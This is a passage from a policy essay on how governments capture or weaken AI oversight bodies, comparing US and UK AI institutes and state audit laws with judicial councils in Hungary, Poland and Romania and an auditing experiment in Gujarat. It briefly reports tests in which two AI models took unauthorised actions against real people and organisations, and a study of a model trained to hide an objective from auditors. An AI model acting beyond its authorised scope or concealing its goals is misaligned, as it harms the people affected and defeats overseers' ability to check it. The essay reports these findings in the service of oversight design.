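A president can now undo staggered terms at agencies like the FTC with a single decision. Trump had already done this at the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation. The board's 24 members serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats fall vacant every two years, so a president would normally need two rounds of appointments to choose a majority. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all of them at once, which left the foundation with no board, director or deputy director, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026).

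The ruling blocks a popular plan for regulating AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing system run by an "independent oversight body", and industry leaders endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend 2026) concludes that a commission whose members the president cannot remove at will is no longer available, and proposes private auditors as a partial buffer. The conclusion seems right for any body that could license models or penalise developers. The ruling removes protection from the regulators that most need it, because these are the powers they are most likely to have to use against the wishes of powerful people.

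### Changes at the top of CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation never had the protection that *Slaughter* removed. No statute sets a term for its director, and the Senate doesn't confirm the appointment. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

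Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing his entry formalities when the department "decided to move in a different direction".

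A government could reasonably object to a director who would be testing a recent employer's models. But officials seem to have objected only after choosing him, when the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing it unrestricted use of its models. A published rule on past employment would have let outsiders tell whether the objection came from concern about conflicts of interest or from a grudge against one company.

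Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Yet the department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, had introduced Fall simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, became acting director, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Raman was still running both organisations on 4 September (ANSI, *Movers and Shakers*, 2026), and the centre still had no permanent head on 8 November (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026).

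An acting head can stay in such a post for a long time because the federal law that limits temporary appointments, generally to 210 days, covers only jobs that need Senate confirmation. The Senate confirmed Raman as head of NIST in May 2026 but has not examined him for this post. He also has a large institute to run.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention. The centre has continued its work under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and on 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A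 run of departures does not by itself establish political capture, but staff whose director might soon leave have nobody well placed to refuse an improper request.

### What the law can still protect

Congress can still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service lists several methods that the Court has not questioned. Congress can require Senate consent for more posts, set procedures that an agency must follow, require a minimum number of members before a board can act, or require a supermajority for its decisions. For example, if an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to act, a president who dismissed the other two would leave the commission unable to act.

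This would frustrate a president who wanted to use the commission against a disfavoured company, but not one who wanted no oversight, because a commission with no members cannot test models. Voting rules of this kind therefore guard against political capture much better than against industry capture, which may be the greater risk where a government shares the industry's wishes.

Rules on notice can also fail to protect officials. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' warning and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors, an outcome similar to that in *Baka*.

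Stronger protection from removal may still be possible for the head of a body that only tests and publishes. The Court did not say whether Congress can still restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a department head and have limited duties. CAISI tests models by agreement and issues voluntary guidance, so Congress could try giving its director a five-year term and letting the Commerce Secretary dismiss them only for cause. The courts might well strike this down, and the protection would probably lapse if the centre gained the power to block a model. American designers may have to choose between a testing body whose head is protected from removal and a regulator with binding powers.

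Parliamentary systems have no equivalent of *Slaughter*. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The Treasury Committee can veto both the appointment and the dismissal of the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility. Parliament could give the head of the AI Security Institute either kind of protection in a short act. A later Parliament could repeal the act by a simple majority, but the government would have to seek the repeal in public, whereas it can now replace the institute's head without any vote.

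Such rules protect members against dismissal much more than against pressure to resign. In January 2025 the chair of Britain's competition regulator, Marcus Bokkerink, left nearly three years before his term ended, after ministers decided that the regulator should do more for economic growth. They chose a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair. Because Bokkerink agreed to step down, nobody had to show grounds for removing him. A duty to publish the reasons for any early departure, and a right for the member to add a statement, would at least make such pressure more embarrassing.

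National AI regulators in the EU can cite the ruling on Hungary's data protection commissioner to argue against early removal, though their argument is perhaps weaker than the commissioner's was. The Court relied on a requirement of "complete independence", while the AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". The AI Office lacks this protection, because the Commission can move its head to another job. The experts on its scientific panel serve renewable terms of only 24 months, so the Commission can drop a troublesome member by not renewing their term.

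AI also changes too fast for some of the courts' solutions, such as nine-year terms. A member finishing such a term now would have taken office in December 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. Six-year terms would bring in newer knowledge, and in the model they are long enough if no government fills more than half of the seats. On a 15-seat board with four government seats, a government could never gain a majority by waiting for terms to end. The founding law should also apply any later change in terms only to members who join after the change. A government that wanted the seats sooner would then have to repeal that protection openly.

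## Powers and legal basis

Secure seats do little to prevent capture if the body has no power to decide anything. Until 2012, ten of the 15 members of Hungary's judicial council were judges. A reform then gave judges all 15 seats, a gain under the European template's membership test, but it also moved the council's decisions to a single office-holder elected by parliament.

### Hungary's office and its council

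The old council had handled appointments, budgets and administration since 1997. In January 2012 the president of the new National Office for the Judiciary took over this work. Orbán's alliance had the two-thirds majority needed to elect the president, and it elected Tünde Handó for a nine-year term. She was a judge whose husband had helped draft the new constitution for Fidesz, Orbán's party.

Handó appointed the heads of the regional and appeal courts, set the number of judges at each court and prepared the courts' budget. She could also cancel a competition for a judge's post. Until 2013 she could move a case to another court, officially to even out workloads, and she sent the corruption trial of a Socialist former deputy mayor of Budapest to the provincial city of Kecskemét. In *Miracle Europe v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that moving a company's lawsuit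 this way had violated the company's right to a tribunal established by law.

The new council supervised the head of the judicial office. It could examine her decisions and object to them, and she needed its consent to prefer a lower-ranked candidate for a post. She could avoid needing that consent by annulling the competition and starting again, or by appointing a temporary court president. The council received its money through the office it supervised. Its strongest tool was to ask parliament to remove her, but removal required a two-thirds vote, as her election had, so the party that had chosen her would decide.

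Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives three conditions for accountability: others can see what an official does, the official must justify it to a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. Hungary's council could see a good deal and demand reasons, but it could not impose consequences.

In 2018 newly elected council members investigated how Handó filled senior court posts and concluded that she had broken the law by annulling competitions without adequate reasons and appointing acting heads instead. Several members and substitutes then resigned, and Handó declared that the council no longer had enough members to act lawfully and stopped cooperating with it. In May 2019 the council asked parliament to remove her, but the governing majority refused. That autumn the same majority elected her to the Constitutional Court. She left the office on 30 November 2019,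 according to Népszava's *Lemondott bírói tisztségéről Handó Tünde* (2026), 13 months before her term would have ended.

The council got real powers only in 2023, when the government wanted the EU to release frozen funds. It gained its own budget and staff, the right to go to court, and a binding say over several of the office president's personnel decisions. It also gained a binding opinion on future candidates for president of the office and president of the Kúria, the supreme court. The reform left the current holders of both posts in place. György Barna Senyei had succeeded Handó at the office in 2019, and his nine-year term runs to 2028. András Zs. Varga had become president of the Kúria in 2021, although the council had voted 13 to 1 against him when its opinion was only advisory. His nine-year term runs to 2029.

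### After the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won its own two-thirds majority in April 2026 after promising to remove senior officials whom Fidesz had appointed. Magyar gave them until 31 May to resign, but they stayed. Parliament then amended the constitution to remove the president, by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting the vote (Šaravanja 2026, *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*). Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the removals of the president and the head of the Constitutional Court dangerous but necessary.

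The government chose a slower method for the two court leaders. Under the amendment, the judicial council can propose a recall, and parliament decides by a two-thirds vote. If the council does nothing, judges can start the procedure themselves. In mid-July the justice ministry was still working out how they would do so, according to Népszava's *Még nincs kész terv Varga Zs. András visszahívására* (2026).

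Many judges disliked the idea of letting them start a recall of the two leaders. The first proposal seemed to need the support of two thirds of all judges, which one judge calculated as about 1,800 signatures out of 2,700. The same judge warned that both leaders had such wide powers that a failed attempt could have serious consequences for those who signed, as Népszava's *Nem lelkesednek a bírók* (2026) reports. Magyar replied that two thirds of those voting would be enough (Népszava's *Reagált a bírák szavaira Magyar Péter* (2026)), so if 900 judges voted, 600 could start a recall. This threshold is easier to reach, but it does not address the fear of reprisals unless the ballot is secret.

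The judges' association Res Iudicata raised a different objection, quoted in Diószegi-Horváth (2026), *Nem örülnek a bírák, hogy az új kormány rájuk lőcsölné vezetőik eltávolítását*. It wanted judges to help choose and recall their leaders, but only future ones. Parliament had elected the current leaders, so the association argued that recalling them would require a political judgement from judges, whose profession forbids them to take political positions. The government's reluctance to dismiss the two outright is understandable after what Orbán did to András Baka, but it left the riskiest step to judges, who had the least protection.

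On 2 December the conflict moved to the council, where members objected to Varga's appointments of judges and court leaders, and six of them asked the head of state to consider starting proceedings to remove him, according to Haász (2026), in *Bírók kérik az államfőt, hogy vizsgálja meg Varga Zs. András kúriai elnök*. The Kúria called their opinion irresponsible and arbitrary and accused them of exceeding their powers (Mohos (2026), in *A Kúria visszavágott a Varga Zs. András elnököt elmozdítani vágyó bíróknak*). Two days later, in *Rendkívüli teljes kúriai ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András*, Haász (2026) reported thirteen objections and said that three of Varga's appointees had resigned and that Varga had called an extraordinary full session of the court.

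In 2018 Handó could stop dealing with the council, whereas Varga has had to answer it in public. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the 2023 powers and how much from the loss of a friendly parliament.

### Parallel bodies

Handó's office replaced a council outright. A government can also create a second body to take the important cases while the old one keeps its staff and name.

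In 2018, Romania took corruption cases against judges and prosecutors away from its National Anticorruption Directorate, which had also won convictions against ministers and party leaders. A new section inside the general prosecutor's office, with posts for 15 prosecutors, took over every suspected offence by a judge or prosecutor. If a case had several suspects and only one was a magistrate, the section took the whole case. Supporters argued that anti-corruption prosecutors could otherwise threaten judges who acquitted their defendants, a reasonable concern. But 15 prosecutors could not handle thousands of complaints, and the section brought only a handful of cases to trial. It also withdrew appeals that the Directorate had filed in corruption cases. In 2019 it charged the Directorate's former head, Laura Codruța Kövesi, while she was a candidate to become the EU's first chief prosecutor,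 a post she went on to win.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a section was acceptable only if the sound administration of justice required it and safeguards prevented its use to exert pressure. Michal Bobek, who wrote about the European template with Kosař, had advised the court on the case. When Romania abolished the section in March 2022, the law gave the cases to other prosecutors approved by the judicial council instead of returning them to the Directorate.

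Poland's version was a court, the Disciplinary Chamber, which began work in 2018. It was formally part of the Supreme Court but had its own budget and staff, and its judges earned 40% more than the court's other judges. All of them were selected through the council whose judge members parliament had chosen. The rest of the Supreme Court lost its role in disciplining judges without any of its members having to leave.

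The case of Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, shows what the Disciplinary Chamber was for. In 2019 he ordered the Sejm to hand over the secret lists of judges who had endorsed candidates for the new council. In February 2020 the chamber suspended him and cut his pay by 40%. The chamber lasted until July 2022, a year after the EU's Court of Justice found that it lacked the necessary independence. Its successor, the Chamber of Professional Liability, has 11 judges, whom the president picks from 33 drawn by lot from the whole Supreme Court. Many of that court's judges had by then joined on the contested council's recommendation, so the change gave judges appointed earlier a chance of a seat but no guarantee.

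### Court presidents and the case list

A court president who decides which division a judge sits in, or which cases she hears, can reward or punish her. This is the least visible method of capture, and it requires no new body or change to the council's powers.

In August 2018 Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, whom the justice minister had just made president of Kraków's regional court, moved Waldemar Żurek to another division against his will. Żurek had been the spokesman of the old judicial council. Nobody had dismissed or disciplined him, and a transfer between divisions looks like routine management. Pawełczyk-Woicka later chaired the new council, and Żurek is now justice minister.

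Random allocation of cases is the usual remedy, and Poland introduced it in the same period. A computer system run by the justice ministry draws the judge for each case. The ministry refused to publish how the draw worked until a court ordered it to, so for years judges had to trust that it was fair, even though the same ministry was replacing their court presidents.

### What AI institutes have to lose

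Hungary's old judicial council had legal powers that its opponents had to take away, but most AI bodies never had any. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. It counts 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, nine of which are dedicated AI regulators. None of the safety institutes among them has enforcement powers.

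Only 22% of the provisions in the survey are in binding law, and no jurisdiction it covers outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. About four in five of the bodies work under mandates older than general-purpose AI. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas studied, which run from risk assessment before release to incident reporting afterwards, so a list of policies can hide how few are binding. The survey leaves out the United States and China, and a count of provisions does not measure how well officials use them. It does show that the typical institute starts with powers as limited as those Hungary's reform left its judges, able to examine and comment but dependent on others to act.

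### Two changes of name

The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" in 2025, by ministerial announcement:

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 |
| Dropped | Work on bias and freedom of speech | "Safety" as the stated purpose |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Role as industry's contact point, more testing of foreign models |
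| Kept | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks and loss of control | Place within NIST, voluntary testing agreements |

The British change narrowed the institute's mandate slightly but left its core work alone. In tests in July 2026, the institute recorded two leading models taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the institute published the result, although it had itself given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Its decision to volunteer this information suggests that it had not lost its function.

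The American change went further, because it changed whom the centre served. Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, described the centre's new role as helping to harness and secure the potential of commercial AI. A testing body can be industry's contact point and still do its work honestly, but its leaders will be under pressure to keep the companies content. Testing continued under the new name, so the renaming alone is weak evidence of hollowing out, and changes in who makes the decisions are better evidence.

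### The American testing framework

President Trump declined to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May 2026. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days. PBS quoted him as objecting to the earlier text because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

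The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works like this:

1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered".
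3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners.

Every step is voluntary for the company, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. The three departments must consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the main developers.

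On 4 August the leading companies agreed to a framework that the administration does not plan to publish. Nolan reports that a mixed group of officials will run the reviews and that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A source told her that nobody had clearly defined the terms that decide which models qualify. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticised the framework as an emerging "de facto licensing regime", while Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, criticised it from the other direction, saying she wanted a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

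The White House task force that followed in October is also led by a security official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with vice-chairs from the Pentagon, the government's personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its risk assessment is due around the start of February 2027.

This resembles the Romanian section in form, since a second route now exists for the models that matter most. The resemblance is limited, because the NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, some of its tests have to stay secret, and CAISI had no legal power to lose. But CAISI can publish what it finds, while the new route is closed to the public by design. If developers come to regard the classified review as the one that counts, they will have less reason to give CAISI early access. The number of unreleased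 models CAISI receives each year would be a good early warning, but nobody publishes it.

### A bill for the centre

On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's text is its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

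The bill gives the Commerce Secretary three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. It sets no term or grounds for removal and gives the Senate no role, so the rapid changes of director in 2026 could happen again. The bill also denies the director any power to regulate or enforce, and leaves the publication of evaluations to the director's discretion. The whole section expires after five years, so a later Congress could end the centre by not renewing the section.

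Information that a company gives the centre stays secret unless the company agrees to its release. No federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the company's related activities. Some protection of this kind is probably necessary while testing is voluntary, because few firms would hand over evidence that could be used against them. But a company could disclose a danger to the centre and then argue that a state regulator may not act on it. Congress could close that gap by limiting the protection to the centre's own copy, so that a regulator who learned of the danger elsewhere could still act on it.

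The bill has one strong safeguard against parallel bodies. White House officials would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Had that rule been in force in June, officials would have had to include the centre in designing the testing framework.

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted on 16 June, required the centre's director to consult AI developers and then publish standards and best practices. The committee's substitute, six days later, weakened the centre somewhat. It drops both duties and requires the centre to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency before defining which systems it covers. Consultation is sensible, but control over that definition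 includes control over how much work the centre has.

The bill still has to pass both chambers, and unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their AI plans are still unclear and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over some of their committees' jurisdiction.

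### Britain without a statute

Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, planned to make the institute an arm's-length body. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to do either. Ministers have meanwhile renamed the institute and moved it to another department, without a vote on either change.

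Hungary shows that a statute alone is not enough. Its judges had a council in law throughout, but the law made that council weak. A short British act would need to list the institute's tasks and oblige ministers to answer its findings in writing by a deadline, since Handó could ignore objections for years without consequence. Assignments inside the institute also need a rule. Random draws suit courts, where any judge can hear most cases, but an institute may have only one team able to test for biological risks. A written record of who tested which model, and of any change of team and the reasons for it, would be more practical.

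The act should also regulate parallel bodies without banning them outright, because two agencies testing the same model can catch each other's mistakes, and spreading powers makes capture harder. It could let any other agency test a model alongside the institute, but require Parliament's consent before an agency tests a model in the institute's place.

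## Money, staff and access to information

France's judicial council can block the justice ministry's choice for most judicial posts, but it has to work from career records that the ministry keeps. The ministry also proposes the candidates for all but the most senior posts, for which the council picks its own. Disciplinary cases usually begin with an inquiry by an inspectorate that answers to the minister, so the minister has a good deal of influence over which judges the council examines.

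Éric Dupond-Moretti became justice minister in July 2020. He had recently represented a police officer whom the investigating judge Édouard Levrault had placed under investigation in Monaco, and he had publicly attacked Levrault's methods. Within weeks the ministry ordered an inquiry into Levrault. The council cleared Levrault in 2022, and a special court acquitted Dupond-Moretti of an unlawful conflict of interest in 2023. The council decided independently, but it could not have stopped the inquiry, which left Levrault under suspicion for two years.

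AI oversight bodies rely on others for more things than judicial councils do, and they rely mostly on the companies they oversee. In several current schemes, those companies also pay the auditor.

### How companies influence policy

Most influence on policy leaves little public record, so researchers have questioned insiders or counted news reports. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in early 2024, when the new institutes had barely started work. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with people at European and British ones. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of possible routes of influence, asked which ones companies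 were using, and counted the interviews that named each route as important:

| Route | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and lobbying through trade associations |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding research that depends on company computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about how a new model was built |
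| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Favourable press coverage |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors, the form of capture described in the original economic theory. No expert thought that companies were trying at the time to shape the institutions that would enforce the rules, but by 2026 the head of Google DeepMind had proposed a design for such an institution. The counts come from a small group weighted towards civil society, and the list probably influenced what people mentioned.

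Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for routes to regulatory capture in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers shared news, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, and two researchers labelled each article independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. Ten instances were cases of the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry. Six of these were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

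These totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but 3% of the Reuters ones. Before their discussions, the two labellers agreed completely on 21 articles and had no label in common on 35. The list also includes conduct such as exaggerating what a product can do, which doesn't necessarily influence regulators. Birhane and colleagues want governments to treat capture as an emergency, but they acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

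Neither study can show how often influence succeeds. Both suggest that companies exert it largely by shaping what officials know and believe, and that secure seats and fixed terms do little to prevent this, because an official whom nobody can dismiss may still have to ask a company how its model works.

### Staff who move between the two sides

Wei and colleagues interviewed an expert who compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists worked outside the industry. Companies can also pay for technical posts inside government that have no other funding. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That may be because experts can spot bad rules, or because the industry had trained them or was funding their posts.

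People have already moved in the other direction. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as Prime Minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year and said he would give his fees to charity. Neither move shows that anyone did a company a favour while in office. But staff who expect to apply to a company later, like judges hoping for promotion, have a reason not to annoy the people who will decide.

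The pay gap makes such moves attractive. In 2025 the UK institute advertised its most senior research jobs at about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), and the general US civil service scale was capped just below $200,000. Anthropic advertised research jobs that year at $315,000 to $560,000, not counting shares.

Nguyen and colleagues propose building a profession of evaluators, with stable careers and scholarships for people who agree to work in government afterwards, as US intelligence agencies do to compete with private pay. They also want conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluation from becoming a "waystation to frontier company employment". Barring evaluators from joining a company whose models they recently tested would be fair only if the institute paid them while they waited. This would cost much less than matching company salaries.

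### Access by permission

Nguyen and colleagues describe how outsiders get to test unreleased models in the United States. A company grants access at its own discretion, for one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. A tester who publishes an unwelcome result may therefore get narrower or later access next time, and the agreement would make this hard for anyone else to detect.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies promise both money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that companies use only internally. To keep the industry's money out of the most sensitive decisions, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" means. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents and access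 to a general-purpose model, and fine a company that refuses.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The most useful evidence on private auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many measurements.

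Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them at random to new rules, leaving 240 under the old ones. The new rules worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
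2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced and remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

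Towards the end, the same engineers visited a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, although auditors still produced too many readings just under the limit.

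Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at their other plants. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the trial.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of it. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

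The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It ordered a power cut or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest report. Part of the average fall also comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

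The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show which had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, and without remeasurement, auditors could take the higher fee and report as before. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that auditors and checkers might start to collude over a longer period.

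### What carries over to AI auditing

The result for firms working under both sets of rules matters most for AI because it shows that capable auditors may report falsely when the client can replace them and truthfully when it can't. An AI audit law that tests only an auditor's competence therefore doesn't address the main problem, which is the client's power to replace the auditor.

Remeasurement is harder to copy in AI oversight. Gujarat's engineers used the same equipment at the same outlet, and everyone agreed on what a correct reading was. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science for testing the most advanced models, and that testers do not report the uncertainty in their results. Two honest teams may therefore disagree, while teams that use the same flawed test will get the same wrong result. A bonus for matching the checkers' results could reward auditors just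 for using the usual tests.

A regulator could test AI auditors by giving them a model with a planted fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract, proposed by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. This would be awkward with a factory but is easier with an AI model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's internals or training data. Such exercises could also show how much access an auditor needs.

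Another difference is that there are few AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, so a firm auditing several plants could expect checks on some of them. If a regulator rechecked one in five annual audits of AI developers, a given developer would have about an even chance of going three years without a check. Rechecking a fifth of the tests in every audit would work better. Learning how a developer's systems work also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields such as finance.

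### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois was the first American state to require annual outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's safety rules, including by following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes these audits as checks against the companies' own standards, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

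The threshold may also leave out important models. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The Illinois act bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, as plants could under Gujarat's old rules. Gujarat at least limited how long an audit firm could keep a client, whereas the Illinois act sets no limit. The ban on financial interests covers only the audit organisation. Individual auditors might hold shares from a previous job, and the report need only list their conflicts of interest.

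Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, but the developer may stop them from taking notes or copies and make them work on its premises. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. The fine for failing to hold an audit is up to $1 million the first time, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

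Some of these limits are reasonable, since nobody should publish an account of how a model helped to design a weapon. Companies also helped shape them. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of company information answered concerns from Anthropic, among others. Illinois could fix the worst flaw cheaply, because the act already makes large developers share the state's costs of running it, and the same charge could pay for auditors whom the state assigns.

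Connecticut is experimenting on a smaller scale under a law its governor signed in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five private verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, describes the scheme as voluntary. BABL AI (2026), a company that sells AI audits, reports that the pilot starts on 1 July 2027.

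State approval can keep out the most lenient or incompetent verifiers, but it also gives the state some power over the ones it approves. The most useful part of the scheme may be its evaluation, which the legislature assigned to an outside policy institute. If that institute also had some of the verifiers' checks repeated, as was done in Gujarat, Connecticut could produce the first real evidence on whether AI verifiers report accurately.

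### Evaluators inside the companies

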